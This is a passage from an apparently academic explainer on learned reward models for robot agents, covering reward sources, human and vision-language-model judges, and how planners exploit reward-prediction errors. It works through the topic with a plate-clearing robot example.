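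This change alone raised performance by 10 to 69 percentage points on visual robot tasks. The agent succeeded more than 75 per cent of the time at pushing an object and more than 90 per cent at assembling parts, two of the hardest tasks, while the unmodified agent learned nothing useful on either. The method also improved DreamerV3, whose reward loss was still about 100 times too small on some robot tasks. The gains were marginal on tasks with clean images and large objects, which fits the explanation because an encoder can keep everything in such images.

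Later systems have borrowed the method, though not always for its original purpose. *DyMoDreamer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reuses the weighting in an appendix, but its main remedy for neglected details is a second encoder for the parts of the image that move. The paper's example is the ball in the video game Pong, which can be a single pixel. *Mixture-of-World Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains one agent on 26 Atari games and uses the same formula to balance the games against each other. Within each game, it adds the image and reward losses with equal weight, so its results provide no evidence about how to balance those two losses. Dreamer 4 instead divides each loss by a running estimate of its typical size.

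The best evidence against the third argument comes from Hansen and Wang. They trained their model for another 30,000 steps in two ways, with and without a reward loss that could alter the transformer. The two versions did not differ significantly in the accuracy of the predicted video or its sensitivity to actions.

I don't think this refutes HarmonyDream. Hansen and Wang froze the encoder, as in Dreamer 4, so the reward could not change what the latent state recorded about each image. They also measured the quality of whole videos, which a lever in the wrong position hardly affects, and did not compare how well the two models performed the tasks. But their result suggests that a large model with a good encoder may gain little from the reward loss.

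Shaping the latent state with rewards can also discard information that later tasks need. If rewards for clearing plates lead the encoder to drop the colour of the napkins, the robot will have to relearn it when someone asks for the blue napkins. Dreamer 4 avoids this by learning its latent states before it sees any rewards, but it therefore loses most of the benefit described in the third argument.

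### Uncertainty about the reward

Unlike a formula, a learned predictor can represent uncertainty about the reward, and an agent could use that to decide what to explore.

Some of this uncertainty comes from chance. For the plates with hidden cracks, the plate robot could predict only the average reward of 0.3. Dreamer 4's reward head could instead assign a probability of about 0.3 to rewards near 1 and 0.7 to rewards near 0. But that wouldn't help the robot explore, because handling more such plates would not change the odds.

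To direct its exploration, a robot needs to estimate how uncertain its reward predictions are, and disagreement within an ensemble of reward models could provide that estimate. Suppose five reward models predict 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 for putting a plate on the upper shelf, and all five predict 0.5 for the lower shelf. The average is 0.5 for both, so a planner that uses only expected reward rates them equally. But the models disagree only about the upper shelf, so the robot would learn more by trying that one.

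The 2020 agent does not do this, because its information gain leaves out the reward model. The nearest evidence concerns uncertainty about images rather than reward. Hansen and Wang sent their agent to places where its video predictions were unreliable. Training on the resulting data raised its score on the ten new tasks from 0.276 to 0.325, while training on data from random actions lowered it to 0.228.

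If a correct reward formula exists, I think an ensemble only repairs a problem that learning the reward created. An agent with the formula has no uncertainty about how to score a state, so it doesn't need to explore to reduce it. When nobody can write a correct formula, the uncertainty exists anyway, and it is better for the agent to represent it than to ignore it.

### When a hand-coded function is better

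If the reward formula is known and the agent can read the state, using the formula directly is usually better than learning a reward model, which can at best reproduce the formula and may get it slightly wrong. An agent that learns from images could still train a reward model to shape its latent state, even if it had another way to score its plans.

Sometimes an agent can recover the readable part of the state from images. *Perception into Imagination* (2026) describes a Dreamer-style navigation agent that tracks its own position and those of its targets. The tracking networks learn from separate recordings with labels from the simulator. The reward model receives these positions along with the latent state, and in imagination the program updates the positions using the agent's predicted motion. The agent still learns its reward, but once the positions are available, a programmer could write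 a one-line reward for getting closer to a target.

A reward formula is also better when data are scarce, because it works from the first step. A learned reward model needs examples, including successful ones, and can miss rare rewards altogether. Even with 2,541 hours of play, Hafner and colleagues had to fill half of Dreamer 4's training sequences with completed tasks.

Finally, a reward formula is easier to change than a learned reward predictor. Dreamer 4 can switch between 20 tasks because its reward head takes the task as an input, but that head was trained on labelled examples of all 20. For a new task, the world model could stay as it is, but the reward head would have to be trained on new examples.

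## Who supplies the rewards that the predictor learns from

A hand-coded reward function gives the planner a function it can call on imagined states and gives the designer a way to define success. A learned reward model does only the first, because it learns to reproduce rewards that have to come from somewhere else.

### The planner's need and the designer's need

In Tschantz and colleagues' 2020 experiments, the benchmark's code calculated every reward that the reward model learned from. Their claim that a reward model removes the need to calculate rewards from states is therefore true of the planner but not of training. On Half Cheetah, the reward for running depends on forward speed and the reward for flipping on angular velocity. If a programmer had swapped the two formulas by mistake, the reward model could have learned the wrong formula just as accurately, and the agent would have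 flipped when it should have run. Dreamer 4's reward head also learned from rewards produced by code, which derived them from game logs.

Suppose the plate robot's rack sits on a scale, and a short program gives a reward of 1 whenever the weight rises by 300 grams. The robot can learn to predict this reward from camera images, so its planner doesn't need a formula for computing it from pixels. But somebody still chose the scale and the threshold, and a saucepan would earn the reward as well as a plate. If a person gives the reward by pressing a button instead, that person has to decide whether a chipped plate counts, or one that leans against a wine glass.

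Learning the reward helps the designer in one way, because a training set needs rewards only for examples that somebody can look at, whereas a formula has to work on every state the planner might simulate. A person giving rewards can recognize a well-placed plate without being able to write a rule for it. Designers can therefore use human judgment, photographs or another model, as long as the result is a number that the reward model can learn to predict.

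### People who rate imagined behaviour

If a person rates only a robot's real behaviour, the robot has to break a plate before the person can rate that outcome. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, proposed asking about imagined behaviour instead. Their method, ReQueST ("reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization"), starts with a world model trained on data that need not come from the task. It searches the model for behaviour worth asking about, and a user labels each step good, unsafe or neutral. An ensemble of four classifiers learns the reward from these labels, and the cycle repeats until the user is satisfied. An agent then plans with the learned reward.

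ReQueST runs four separate searches. One looks for behaviour on which the four classifiers disagree, and another for behaviour unlike anything the user has labelled. A third looks for the highest predicted reward, which finds states whose reward the model overestimates. The last looks for the lowest predicted reward, because unsafe states are rare in ordinary data and the classifiers need examples of them. In a car-racing game, leaving out this last search did the most harm.

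The reward depends on both the user's labels and the fixed value the designer gives each label. The predicted reward is the probability of each label multiplied by its value, summed over the three labels. In a navigation task, Reddy and colleagues used 1 for good, −10 for unsafe and 0 for neutral. In the racing game they used 10, −1 and 0, so that the car would not drive too cautiously. With the same answers from the same user, these two sets of values can produce opposite behaviour. Suppose the plate robot could carry two plates at once, with a probability of 0.9 for good and 0.1 for unsafe. Under the first set, the predicted reward is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, so the robot would do better to leave the plates on the table. Under the second, it is 9 − 0.1 = 8.9, so the robot would do better to carry them.

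The navigation task had a goal region and a trap. The agent started far from the trap in training and close to it in the test. At first, the reward model predicted high rewards well beyond the goal, because the good states it had learned from lay in that direction. The search for high rewards turned up these states beyond the goal, and labelling them "neutral" corrected the error. In the end the model recognized every unsafe state, and the agent never entered the trap. Agents whose reward models had learned only from real behaviour failed 75 per cent of the time.

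This comparison favours ReQueST, because Reddy and colleagues designed the task so that an agent would rarely meet the trap in training. When they tested the agents from the same starting state as in training, ReQueST did no better than the alternatives, and sometimes did worse. Their users were also programs that applied a known reward function, so the experiments show that ReQueST generates useful queries but do not show whether people can answer them.

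### ReQueST with real people

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with paid contractors. The agent sees a small arena from a first-person view and must eat three apples by moving close to them. One apple is behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. In one version the arena has no walls, and falling off the edge is the unsafe event.

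Twenty contractors first spent 160 hours exploring the arena while trying not to fall. Rahtz and colleagues used the resulting 15,000 recordings to train a world model that predicts images. Contractors then rated 700 short imagined clips by drawing a *reward sketch*, a curve showing how well the agent is doing at each moment. The first 500 clips came from random actions, and the other 200 from searches for the highest and lowest predicted reward. Rahtz and colleagues put the total rating time at 10 hours, but their figure of about 90 seconds per sketch implies 17.5 hours. Either total is small compared with the 160 hours of exploration.

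Rahtz and colleagues set the goal by giving the contractors written rules for drawing rewards. The contractors were to draw 0 when no apple was in view, 5 when the agent was close to one, 10 when it was very close, and −10 as soon as it came too near the edge, even if an apple was also near. These rules were a reward function in English, and the contractors' job was to apply it to images, which no simple program could do.

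The ReQueST agent ate two of the three apples on average, while an agent acting at random ate one. A model-free agent trained on the true rewards ate all three, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times while learning. ReQueST reduced unsafe events by a factor of 3 to 20, and contractors' mistakes caused all the unsafe events during training. Performance levelled off after about 250 sketches, so more sketches would probably not have helped much.

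The form of the ratings mattered more than their number. When the ratings were labels of good, unsafe or neutral instead of sketches, the agent barely managed to eat one apple. The label "good" applied only when the agent ate an apple, which happened in only about 10 of the 500 random clips. Sketches give information about every moment, including how promising an approach is.

But if the sketches rate only closeness, the agent's best plan is to walk up to an apple and stay there. The reward model received one image at a time, so it couldn't detect that an apple had just disappeared. Rahtz and colleagues therefore added a hand-coded rule to reward eating, which the ratings had left out. The rule gave a bonus of 100 when the predicted reward reached 0.7 and then fell to 0.1 or less within 15 steps. Eating an apple triggers this rule, but so does walking up to an apple and turning sharply away.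 The agent sometimes did this, and could then turn back and collect the bonus again.

Rahtz and colleagues can't predict how much data their method would need for a real task such as loading a dishwasher. They also note that the method works best when it can learn from nearly unsafe states, such as standing close to an edge. But a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor goes from safe to unsafe almost instantly. They suggest that a world model might learn from dropped plastic cups instead, which would suit the plate robot too, if plastic and porcelain fall and bounce in similar enough ways.

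### Photographs of success

Drawing curves over hundreds of clips is tedious, and some tasks are easier to specify with pictures of the finished result. A *success classifier* learns to distinguish such pictures from other images, and its estimated probability of success serves as the reward.

The images of failure can mislead the classifier. Suppose the user photographs plates in the rack as examples of success, and the robot collects images of failure by moving at random, which mostly leaves the plates on the table. A classifier can separate the two sets by whether the table is empty. The robot then learns to push the plates onto the floor. The classifier gives this result a high score because the table is empty and its training images included no plates on the floor.

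VICE, a method that Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, keeps adding images of the robot's latest behaviour as examples of failure. A simplified calculation shows why this works, even though some of those images will show success. If the classifier sees equal numbers of user photographs and robot images, its best score for a given scene is

share among photographs / (share among photographs + share among robot images).

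Suppose every photograph shows a plate in the rack, as do 5 per cent of the robot's images, while another 20 per cent show a plate on the floor. A plate in the rack scores 1 / 1.05 = 0.95, and a plate on the floor scores 0. Once the robot succeeds every time, the score for success drops to 1 / 2 = 0.5, but this is still higher than the score for the floor. (The real classifier also takes into account how likely the robot was to choose its action.)

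Fu and colleagues compared VICE with a fixed classifier whose examples of failure came only from random behaviour. In one task, a simulated four-legged robot had to reach a point 3 metres away. On average, it ended 2.71 metres from the goal with the fixed classifier and 0.64 metres away with VICE. An agent that received the true reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere ended 1.61 metres away. VICE probably did better than this agent because its classifier's score rises as the robot gets closer. VICE needed many examples, from 500 successful states in this task to 10,000 in a task where an arm pushed an object.

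Pictures of success also don't show how often success should happen. Fu and colleagues let the designer require success at every step, at a given time, or at least once. They tested the first and last options on an arm that throws a block at a target, using a hand-written success probability. The block's closest distance to the target was 0.25 when the arm had to succeed at least once and 0.36 when it had to succeed at every step, but its average distance was about the same. If the plate robot only had to succeed at least once, it could take the plate out again.

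A year later, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) made the approach practical on a real robot arm in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*. The user supplied 80 images of success per task, then answered between 25 and 75 yes-or-no questions during training. Each question showed the image with the highest predicted probability of success among those collected since the previous question. They also tried asking about the images with the most uncertain predictions, but this worked less well. A robot trained to seek high scores is harmed mainly by failures that look like successes, and those are among the highest-scoring images.

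They tested the method on pushing a mug onto a coaster, draping a cloth over a box, and putting a book on a shelf. The table gives the success rate over ten trials, after 90 minutes to 4 hours of practice.

| Source of reward | Mug | Cloth | Book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed classifier | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Fresh failures only | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| Questions only | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| Fresh failures and questions | 100% | 100% | 100% |

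The cloth task also shows that a convenient formula can miss the goal of the task. Singh and colleagues tried a hand-written reward for moving the gripper to its final position. The gripper went straight there, but the cloth did not end up over the box.

None of these robots planned with a world model, so all their examples of failure came from real images. A planner that searches imagined futures may find failures that the robot has never produced in reality. The classifier would then also need imagined examples, and ReQueST's search for high predicted rewards is one way to get them.

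### Vision-language models as judges

Designers have to collect new photographs and questions for each task. More recent systems therefore use a *vision-language model*, which takes images and text as input. Given a video of the robot and the instruction "put the plate in the rack", it returns a score. The designer only has to write the instruction, as long as the model can tell whether the robot has followed it.

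*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 of these models on 2,831 recordings of real robots. Each model scored the recordings from 1 to 5, where 1 means no change towards the goal, 4 means that a single minor requirement is missing, and 5 means that the robot has met every requirement. The best general-purpose model, GPT-5 mini, differed from the human-checked scores by 0.69 points on average. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google DeepMind had trained for robotics, was off by 0.91, and the weakest model by 1.61. The tests date from January 2026, and newer models may do better.

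Lee and colleagues also trained two judges, and the larger one had the lowest error, 0.67. Failures were scarce, as they were for the success classifiers, because most recordings of robots show a person or a skilled program completing a task. So they turned successful recordings into failures by cutting videos short, or by keeping the video and changing the instruction. For example, a robot that puts a pepper in a pot has failed to "clean the pot". Without these artificial failures, the smaller judge's error rose from 0.85 to 1.45.

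The more important test is whether a robot can learn from the scores. Lee and colleagues trained a real robot arm on two tasks, with one score at the end of each attempt, and measured its success over 20 trials.

| Source of reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward, larger judge | 50% | 80% |
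| Person | 75% | 90% |

The trained judge was clearly useful, and on the drawer task it came close to a person. With 20 trials, though, the difference between 80 and 90 per cent is only two successes. The person gave only scores of 0 or 1, while the judges used the full scale. This may have helped the judges, because in simulation learned scores on a five-point scale had worked better than learned yes-or-no scores.

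In those simulations, more accurate judges produced more successful robots, with a correlation of 0.83. Rahtz and colleagues had found only a weak relation between the test error of their reward models and the performance of their agents. One reason they give is that their test clips did not represent the states the agent later visited. A judge's benchmark score therefore predicts the robot's success better when the benchmark resembles what the robot will do during training.

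### How much depends on the wording

When the goal is given as a sentence, two sentences with the same meaning should produce the same reward. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) found in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* that they often produce different ones. In their example, a model gave the same video opposite scores depending on whether the instruction was to pick up a radish and then put it in a bowl, or to put it in the bowl after picking it up.

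They collected 2,390 recordings from the RoboReward benchmark and 21,673 rewordings of the instructions, and counted how often a model gave the same video both a failing score (1 or 2) and a passing one (4 or 5). The hardest rewordings replaced a description of an action with a description of its result, or the reverse. On these, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave contradictory scores for 61 per cent of the videos and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 16 per cent. The two judges from Lee and colleagues did so for 9 and 11 per cent, but they had the advantage of training on recordings from the same collections. Larger models were not reliably more consistent.

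Average accuracy doesn't reveal this problem. On the hardest rewordings, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the same average error, 0.97. Jeung and colleagues then had each model pick the best of 20 recorded attempts at a task. Gemini's picks had an average true score of 3.22, barely above the 3.16 of a random choice, while Claude's averaged 3.98. Always picking the best attempt would have averaged 4.56.

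Training can reduce the contradictions. Jeung and colleagues trained a small model on correct scores and penalised it for giving different scores to different wordings, and its rate of contradiction fell from 20 to 6 per cent. Much of this improvement may come from the correct scores rather than the penalty, since the smaller judge from Lee and colleagues, which has the same base model but no such penalty, had a rate of 9 per cent.

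### Judges and imagined video

Both benchmarks use recordings of real robots. If an agent learns inside a world model, the judge would have to score video that the model generates. That video may be blurred or physically impossible, so a judge that is accurate on recordings could be less accurate on it.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models*, built a judge for imagined video. It first describes 32 frames without access to the instruction, so that the instruction can't influence what it reports. It then lists the requirements of the task and compares them with the video. Fixed rules turn its verdicts into numbers for task completion (T), physical plausibility (P) and visual quality (V), and the reward is

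(0.7 T + 0.2 P + 0.1 V) × (0.5 + 0.5 P),

unless the task has clearly failed or the video leaves the outcome too uncertain, in which case it is zero.

Suppose an imagined plate passes through the kettle and lands in the rack. With T = 1, P = 0.25 for a major physical defect and V = 1, the reward is 0.53. If the robot instead lifts the plate plausibly but never reaches the rack, T is 0.45, P and V are 1, and the reward is 0.62, so the half-finished task scores higher. This ranking is reasonable because a real plate can't pass through a kettle, but it follows from weights that Li and colleagues set by hand. They arrived at their design after testing 16 versions on 180 videos.

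Training with this judge improved three open video world models on benchmarks. But the rewards trained the world models to produce better videos and did not train a robot to act inside them, so the results don't show how well a robot would learn from a judge's scores of its imagined behaviour.

Using a large vision-language model as the judge inside a planner also takes too much compute, because a planner like the 2020 agent's scores so many imagined states at each step. It takes less compute to have the judge score recorded episodes once and train a small reward model on those scores. The planner then calls only the small model, which will reproduce the judge's mistakes and add some of its own.

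### Changing the goal

The sources of reward also differ in how easily someone can change the goal. Suppose the household now wants the robot to clear only glasses. If the rewards come from code, a programmer has to change the rule, which may take one line or, if the rule relies on a scale under the rack, a different sensor. If they come from ratings, somebody has to rate new clips, which took about 10 hours in the apple experiment. If they come from a success classifier, somebody has to provide new photographs and answer another round of questions. If they come from a vision-language model, somebody has to rewrite the sentence that describes the goal.

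In each case, the reward model also has to learn the new rewards. Whether a mug counts as a glass depends on the programmer's rule, the rater's judgment, the choice of photographs, or both the wording of the prompt and the judge's training data.

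## Prediction errors and planners that exploit them

Even if the household has settled what it wants and the plate robot receives the right reward at every step, the robot's planner relies on predictions of those rewards, which can be too low or too high. The planner may not steer the robot towards a good outcome if the reward model predicts too little reward for it, and will steer the robot towards a bad outcome if the model predicts too much.

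### Rewards that the model misses

*DreamSmooth* (Lee, Abbeel and Lee, 2023) compared DreamerV3's predicted and actual rewards on four tasks with rare, large rewards: a robot arm doing a series of jobs at a desk, a robot hand turning a block, a wheel loader tipping rocks into a truck, and Crafter, a two-dimensional game that resembles Minecraft. The reward model missed many of the rare rewards, including most of those in Crafter.

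The agents failed at the steps where their models predicted reward poorly. In the desk environment, the model did not reliably predict the reward for the second task, and the agent got stuck after the first. The loader's model failed to predict the rewards for dumping rocks in the truck, and the loader often dropped the rocks outside it.

Part of the difficulty is predicting exactly when a reward arrives. In the desk task, a large reward arrives when a block first touches a bin, and the images just before and after look almost the same. Suppose the plate robot receives a reward of 1 at step 10, when a plate touches the rack. A model that predicts the reward at step 11 is off by 1 at both steps, for a total squared error of 2, while a model that predicts no reward has a total of only 1. Lee, Abbeel and Lee suggest that reward models therefore learn not to predict rare rewards.

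This can't be the whole explanation. A model that cannot tell steps 9, 10 and 11 apart could predict one third at each. Its squared error would be 0.67, lower than for either other prediction, and its predicted total reward would be correct. DreamerV3 also doesn't train its reward model with squared error. Like Dreamer 4, it assigns probabilities to a fixed set of reward values. When Lee, Abbeel and Lee tried squared error and absolute error on the desk task, the problem remained.

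They also tested two other explanations. Making the reward model larger had almost no effect. Drawing half the training sequences from those that contained a rare reward helped, though less than their own remedy, so the shortage of examples is part of the problem.

That remedy, reward smoothing, takes one line of code. Before storing an episode, the program spreads each reward over neighbouring steps and keeps the total the same. If it spreads a reward of 1 evenly over nine steps, each step gets 0.11. Predicting the smoothed reward one step late then gives a total squared error of 0.025, while predicting no reward gives 0.11, so the late prediction is now the better one.

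Lee, Abbeel and Lee tried three ways of smoothing rewards. Gaussian and uniform smoothing spread a reward over earlier and later steps, and an exponential moving average spreads it only over later ones. All three improved on plain DreamerV3 in the desk, hand and loader tasks. On standard benchmarks where rewards are easy to predict, smoothing made little difference.

In Crafter, smoothing improved reward prediction for 15 of the 19 achievements the agents reached. This comparison favours smoothing, because a prediction counted as correct if it exceeded half the target at the right step, and smoothing lowers the target. A prediction had to exceed 0.5 for an unsmoothed reward of 1, but 0.06 was enough when that reward was spread over nine steps.

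Yet agents trained with Gaussian or uniform reward smoothing played Crafter worse than agents trained without smoothing. Lee, Abbeel and Lee suspect that false positives are the cause. Both kinds of smoothing spread some of a reward to earlier steps, so the model has to predict it before the agent has earned it. A robot rewarded for putting a plate in a rack would get part of its reward for holding the plate above the rack, even if it then put the plate back on the table.

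Tests with one-sided smoothing support this explanation, though only in one game. Agents played best when smoothing spread rewards only to later steps, less well when it spread them both ways, and worst when it spread them only to earlier steps. The reward models that had to anticipate rewards also predicted more rewards where there were none.

Later systems, including Dreamer 4, mostly give the reward model more to learn from. *WoVR* (2026), a method for training robots inside a video world model, uses one network to detect success in a predicted frame and another to rate progress on an 11-level scale from four consecutive frames. Its training set balances the levels so that rare ones appear often enough. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) trains the reward predictor together with the video model and includes attempts that nearly succeed. These attempts look much like successes, so they are likely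 to cause false positives in a predictor trained without them.

### Why planning selects for errors

A false positive does more damage in a planner than its size suggests, because the planner looks for high scores. The planner that Tschantz and colleagues built in 2020 compares 700 candidate plans in each round. Suppose all 700 would earn the same true reward, and the model's score for each plan has an independent Gaussian error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. (Independent errors of about 0.18 in each of a plan's 30 reward predictions would add up to this.)

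The scores are right on average, but the planner picks the plan with the highest score, which tends to be an overestimate. The largest of 700 such errors averages about 3.1, compared with about 1.5 for 10 candidates. Searching more plans therefore makes the chosen plan's score less trustworthy, even though the individual predictions are as accurate as before.

If one of the 700 plans is truly better than the rest by 1, the planner picks it only about 2 per cent of the time. That is about 15 times as often as random choice would, so the predictions are still useful, but the planner usually picks a plan that ranks first only because of a large prediction error.

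In practice the errors are correlated, because similar plans lead to similar states and a network tends to misjudge similar states in the same way. This reduces the number of separate chances for a large error, but it also lets the cross-entropy method concentrate its search around one. In the example, the planner sets up the next round using the 70 candidates with the best scores, and those scores are already too high by about 1.75 on average. If nearby plans share the same error, the next round will contain more overrated plans.

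*Model exploitation* occurs when a planner chooses a plan that looks good only because the learned model is wrong about it. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes extreme cases in which an agent finds behaviour that has an unrealistically high predicted reward but fails in the real environment. The preference prior in the 2020 agent penalises predictions above the maximum reward, but the planner can still favour a plan because the model falsely predicts an ordinary reward for it.

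The mistake can be in the dynamics or in the reward. The dynamics model might wrongly predict that a plate will pass through the kettle and land in the rack. The reward model then correctly predicts 1 for a plate in the rack, but the robot can't get the plate there that way. Or the dynamics model might correctly predict that a white napkin will land in the rack, and the reward model might predict 1 because the napkin looks like a plate. An agent that learns its reward as well as its dynamics is exposed to both kinds of error. PETS uses a hand-coded reward function, so if that function is right, only dynamics errors affect it.

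An error in the dynamics model can also lead to an error in the reward model, because the dynamics model may predict a state that could never occur, and the reward model has had no training on such a state. Reward tampering is a separate problem, because it can happen even when every prediction is correct.

### When a wrong model reverses a ranking

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives model exploitation a formal definition. A *policy* π is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Let J_T(π) be the total reward that π earns on average if the world follows the transition model T, with later rewards discounted. Two transition models T and T′ are exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

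J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π).

If T is the real world and T′ is the learned model, then π is better in reality and π′ is better under the model. The definition concerns only the ranking, not how large the difference is or whether a planner would find these two policies.

The main theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions. It assumes that the agent can choose at least one policy along with every slight variation of that policy's action probabilities. Any pair of transition models is then exploitable, unless both rank all the policies identically or one gives every policy the same value.

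The proof depends on how a policy's value changes with its action probabilities. If some small change raises the value under T and lowers it under T′, then small steps in that direction and in the opposite direction give two policies that the models rank in opposite order. Such a change exists unless the two values rise most steeply in exactly the same direction. The value is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, so if these directions agree throughout even a small region, the two models must rank all policies alike.

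The theorem applies even when the agent can choose only among nearly optimal policies. It also applies to reward errors, where the dynamics are fixed and two reward functions differ. Skalse and colleagues had already proved that case in 2022.

The results for dynamics and reward differ when the agent chooses from a finite list of policies. For rewards, under a mild condition, there is always a second reward function that ranks the list differently without reversing any preference. It can do this by giving equal value to two policies that the first function values differently. For dynamics, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a counterexample to the same claim, with two states and three policies. One policy earns 1 at every step, another earns 0 at every step, and the third earns 1 in one state and 0 in the other. The ranking of these policies is the same under every transition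 model.

The counterexample shows that the guarantee for rewards does not carry over to dynamics. Exploitation is impossible in this example, so it does not show that exploitation is unavoidable on a finite list. The general conditions for avoiding exploitation on finite lists are still unknown.

A reversal may also be too small to matter. The second theorem therefore counts a reversal only if each model prefers its own favourite by more than some amount ε. It assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and measures how far ahead the agent looks by its *effective horizon*, 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount on later rewards. A discount of 0.9 gives an effective horizon of 10 steps. No reversal larger than ε is possible if the effective horizon is at most

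H = ½ [ 1 + ε + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ].

Here δ is the largest error in the model's transition probabilities for any state and action, measured in total variation distance. If ε is 1, this *safe horizon* is 11 steps when δ is 0.01 and 101 steps when δ is 0.0001. To plan about ten times as far ahead, the agent needs a model whose largest error is 100 times smaller.

The formula is exact for the worst case, but reversals in typical cases can be much smaller. In two examples with an effective horizon of 10, the largest reversals were 0.66 and 4.35, while the formula's limits were 8.79 and 8.52. The formula is also hard to apply because δ covers every state, including those the agent has never visited, so the agent can't measure it from its own data.

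The safe horizon assumes that both models use the same, correct reward function. A similar bound applies to reward errors. If no reward prediction is off by more than e, the value of any policy is off by at most e times the effective horizon, and no reversal can be larger than that. With errors of up to 0.1 and an effective horizon of 10, reversals of up to 1 are possible.

### Why a low average error is not enough

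That bound depends on the reward model's largest error, whereas training reduces its average error on stored data. This average can be small even if the reward model causes the planner to choose very poor actions.

Suppose the reward model is exactly right on 99.9 per cent of the plate robot's stored examples. The other 0.1 per cent show a plate balanced on the edge of the rack, about to fall. The model predicts a reward of 1 for these, but the true reward is 0, so the mean squared error is only 0.001. Placing a plate carefully gives an average reward of 0.9, because a few plates break, and the model predicts this correctly. The planner therefore chooses to balance plates on the edge, and the robot gets 0 instead of 0.9. The difference between the best reward available and the reward the agent gets is its *regret*, here 0.9.

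A low enough mean squared error would prevent this. If the model is never off by more than 0.1, the regret is at most 0.2, because the chosen plan's score can be at most 0.1 too high and the best plan's at most 0.1 too low. Balanced plates make up only a thousandth of the data, so an error of 0.1 on them adds just 0.00001 to the mean squared error. To guarantee the limit of 0.1 for those plates, the mean squared error would have to fall from 0.001 to 0.00001. If the stored data included no balanced plates, even a mean squared error of zero would not guarantee this limit.

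Li and colleagues found a similar problem with reward models for generated video. They trained video world models to score well on two general-purpose reward models, VideoAlign and UnifiedReward-Flex. Here the training changed the video model itself, so the model could raise its score by producing different pictures. The scores moved within a narrow range, and the videos hardly improved.

Some videos scored well despite failing the task. In these, blur or shadow hid physical defects, the robot barely moved, the background had lost its detail, or the result matched the instruction but was physically impossible.

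Li and colleagues then scored 60 clips that showed a failure or hid the outcome. Both reward models gave all 60 a reward above zero, though this count doesn't show how high the rewards were. Li and colleagues' own judge did better only because of its rule that failed or unclear attempts earn zero. Without that rule, it gave positive rewards to 48 or 51 of the clips, depending on the language model it used.

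With the rule, those numbers fell to 0 and 3. The judge also gave zero to at most one of 20 clips that showed real progress. But Li and colleagues had developed the judge on these same clips, and an automatic system had produced the labels. A fixed set of clips is also an easier test than a search that keeps generating new clips with a video model to find higher scores.

### Ensembles and pessimism

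The simplest defence is to train several reward models and average their predictions. If five models have independent errors, averaging reduces the standard deviation of the error from 1 to 0.45. In the example with 700 plans, the winning score would then be about 1.4 too high instead of 3.1. But models trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes. For example, if no training image shows a napkin in the rack, all five models may mistake the napkin for a plate. If half the error variance is common to all five, the winning score is still about 2.4 too high.

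A pessimistic planner also subtracts a penalty when the models disagree. The five reward models gave both shelves of the rack an average of 0.5, but they disagreed about the upper shelf and agreed about the lower one. Subtracting one standard deviation leaves 0.18 for the upper shelf and 0.5 for the lower, so the robot uses the lower shelf. This avoids a possible mistake, but if the upper shelf is better, the robot may never find out.

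Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, also object that pessimism gives up some of the exploration and generalisation that make learned models attractive. A planner could instead reject imagined experience that the training data do not support, but it would need a threshold. According to the survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a strict threshold throws away useful experience, while a loose one admits states that the model cannot predict.

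The 2020 agent has neither defence against reward errors, because its ensemble does not include the reward model. Disagreement about transitions raises a plan's score through the information gain, so the agent goes to places where its model is unreliable. This is useful if it can learn from the visit and risky if the visit breaks something.

*Optimistic World Models* (2026) goes further and biases the model towards transitions with higher rewards during training. This improved DreamerV3 and a similar agent, STORM, on many benchmarks, especially on several tasks with rare rewards. Optimism can work when the agent can test its predictions, because visiting a state with less reward than predicted produces data that correct the error. It is a poor choice when the agent can't risk such visits.

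### Fresh data

An agent that keeps acting and retraining can correct reward predictions that are too high, because its plans take it to the states where those rewards are predicted. The 2020 agent retrains after every episode. Predictions that are too low are harder to correct. If the reward model predicts 0 for a shelf that earns 1, visiting that shelf adds nothing to a plan's predicted reward, so the robot may never collect the data that would reveal the mistake.

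In *Rollback*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the value of fresh data on a real robot. They trained the robot inside a video world model, which they kept updating with data from the robot's real attempts. In a task that involved throwing a ball into a bucket, its success rate rose from 26 to 40 per cent (36 of 90 test throws) in eight hours. With a fixed world model, it reached only 27 per cent (24 of 90).

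The updates corrected the dynamics model. Luo and colleagues checked the reward model separately, by replaying the actions from eight failed attempts to remove a block from a tower. They ran each attempt through the world model five times, and the reward model classified none of the 40 results as a success. This is encouraging, but a planner would be a harder test than recorded actions, because it would search for actions that the reward model scores too highly. Since every attempt was a failure, the check also can't show whether the reward model misses successes.

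Collecting new data takes time, and the robot sometimes breaks plates in the process. An agent that has to learn from a fixed set of recordings can't collect any, and *World Models* notes that this makes errors in the model more dangerous. One solution is to correct the model before the robot acts, as ReQueST does for rewards by asking questions about imagined behaviour.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues do something similar for dynamics. Their method shows a person two imagined sequences and asks which is more physically realistic. In their example, one imagined route through a maze reaches the goal in 3 steps by passing through a wall, and another takes 7 steps along the corridors. Someone asked instead which route does better at the task may prefer the shortcut, which would reinforce the exploitation of the model's error.

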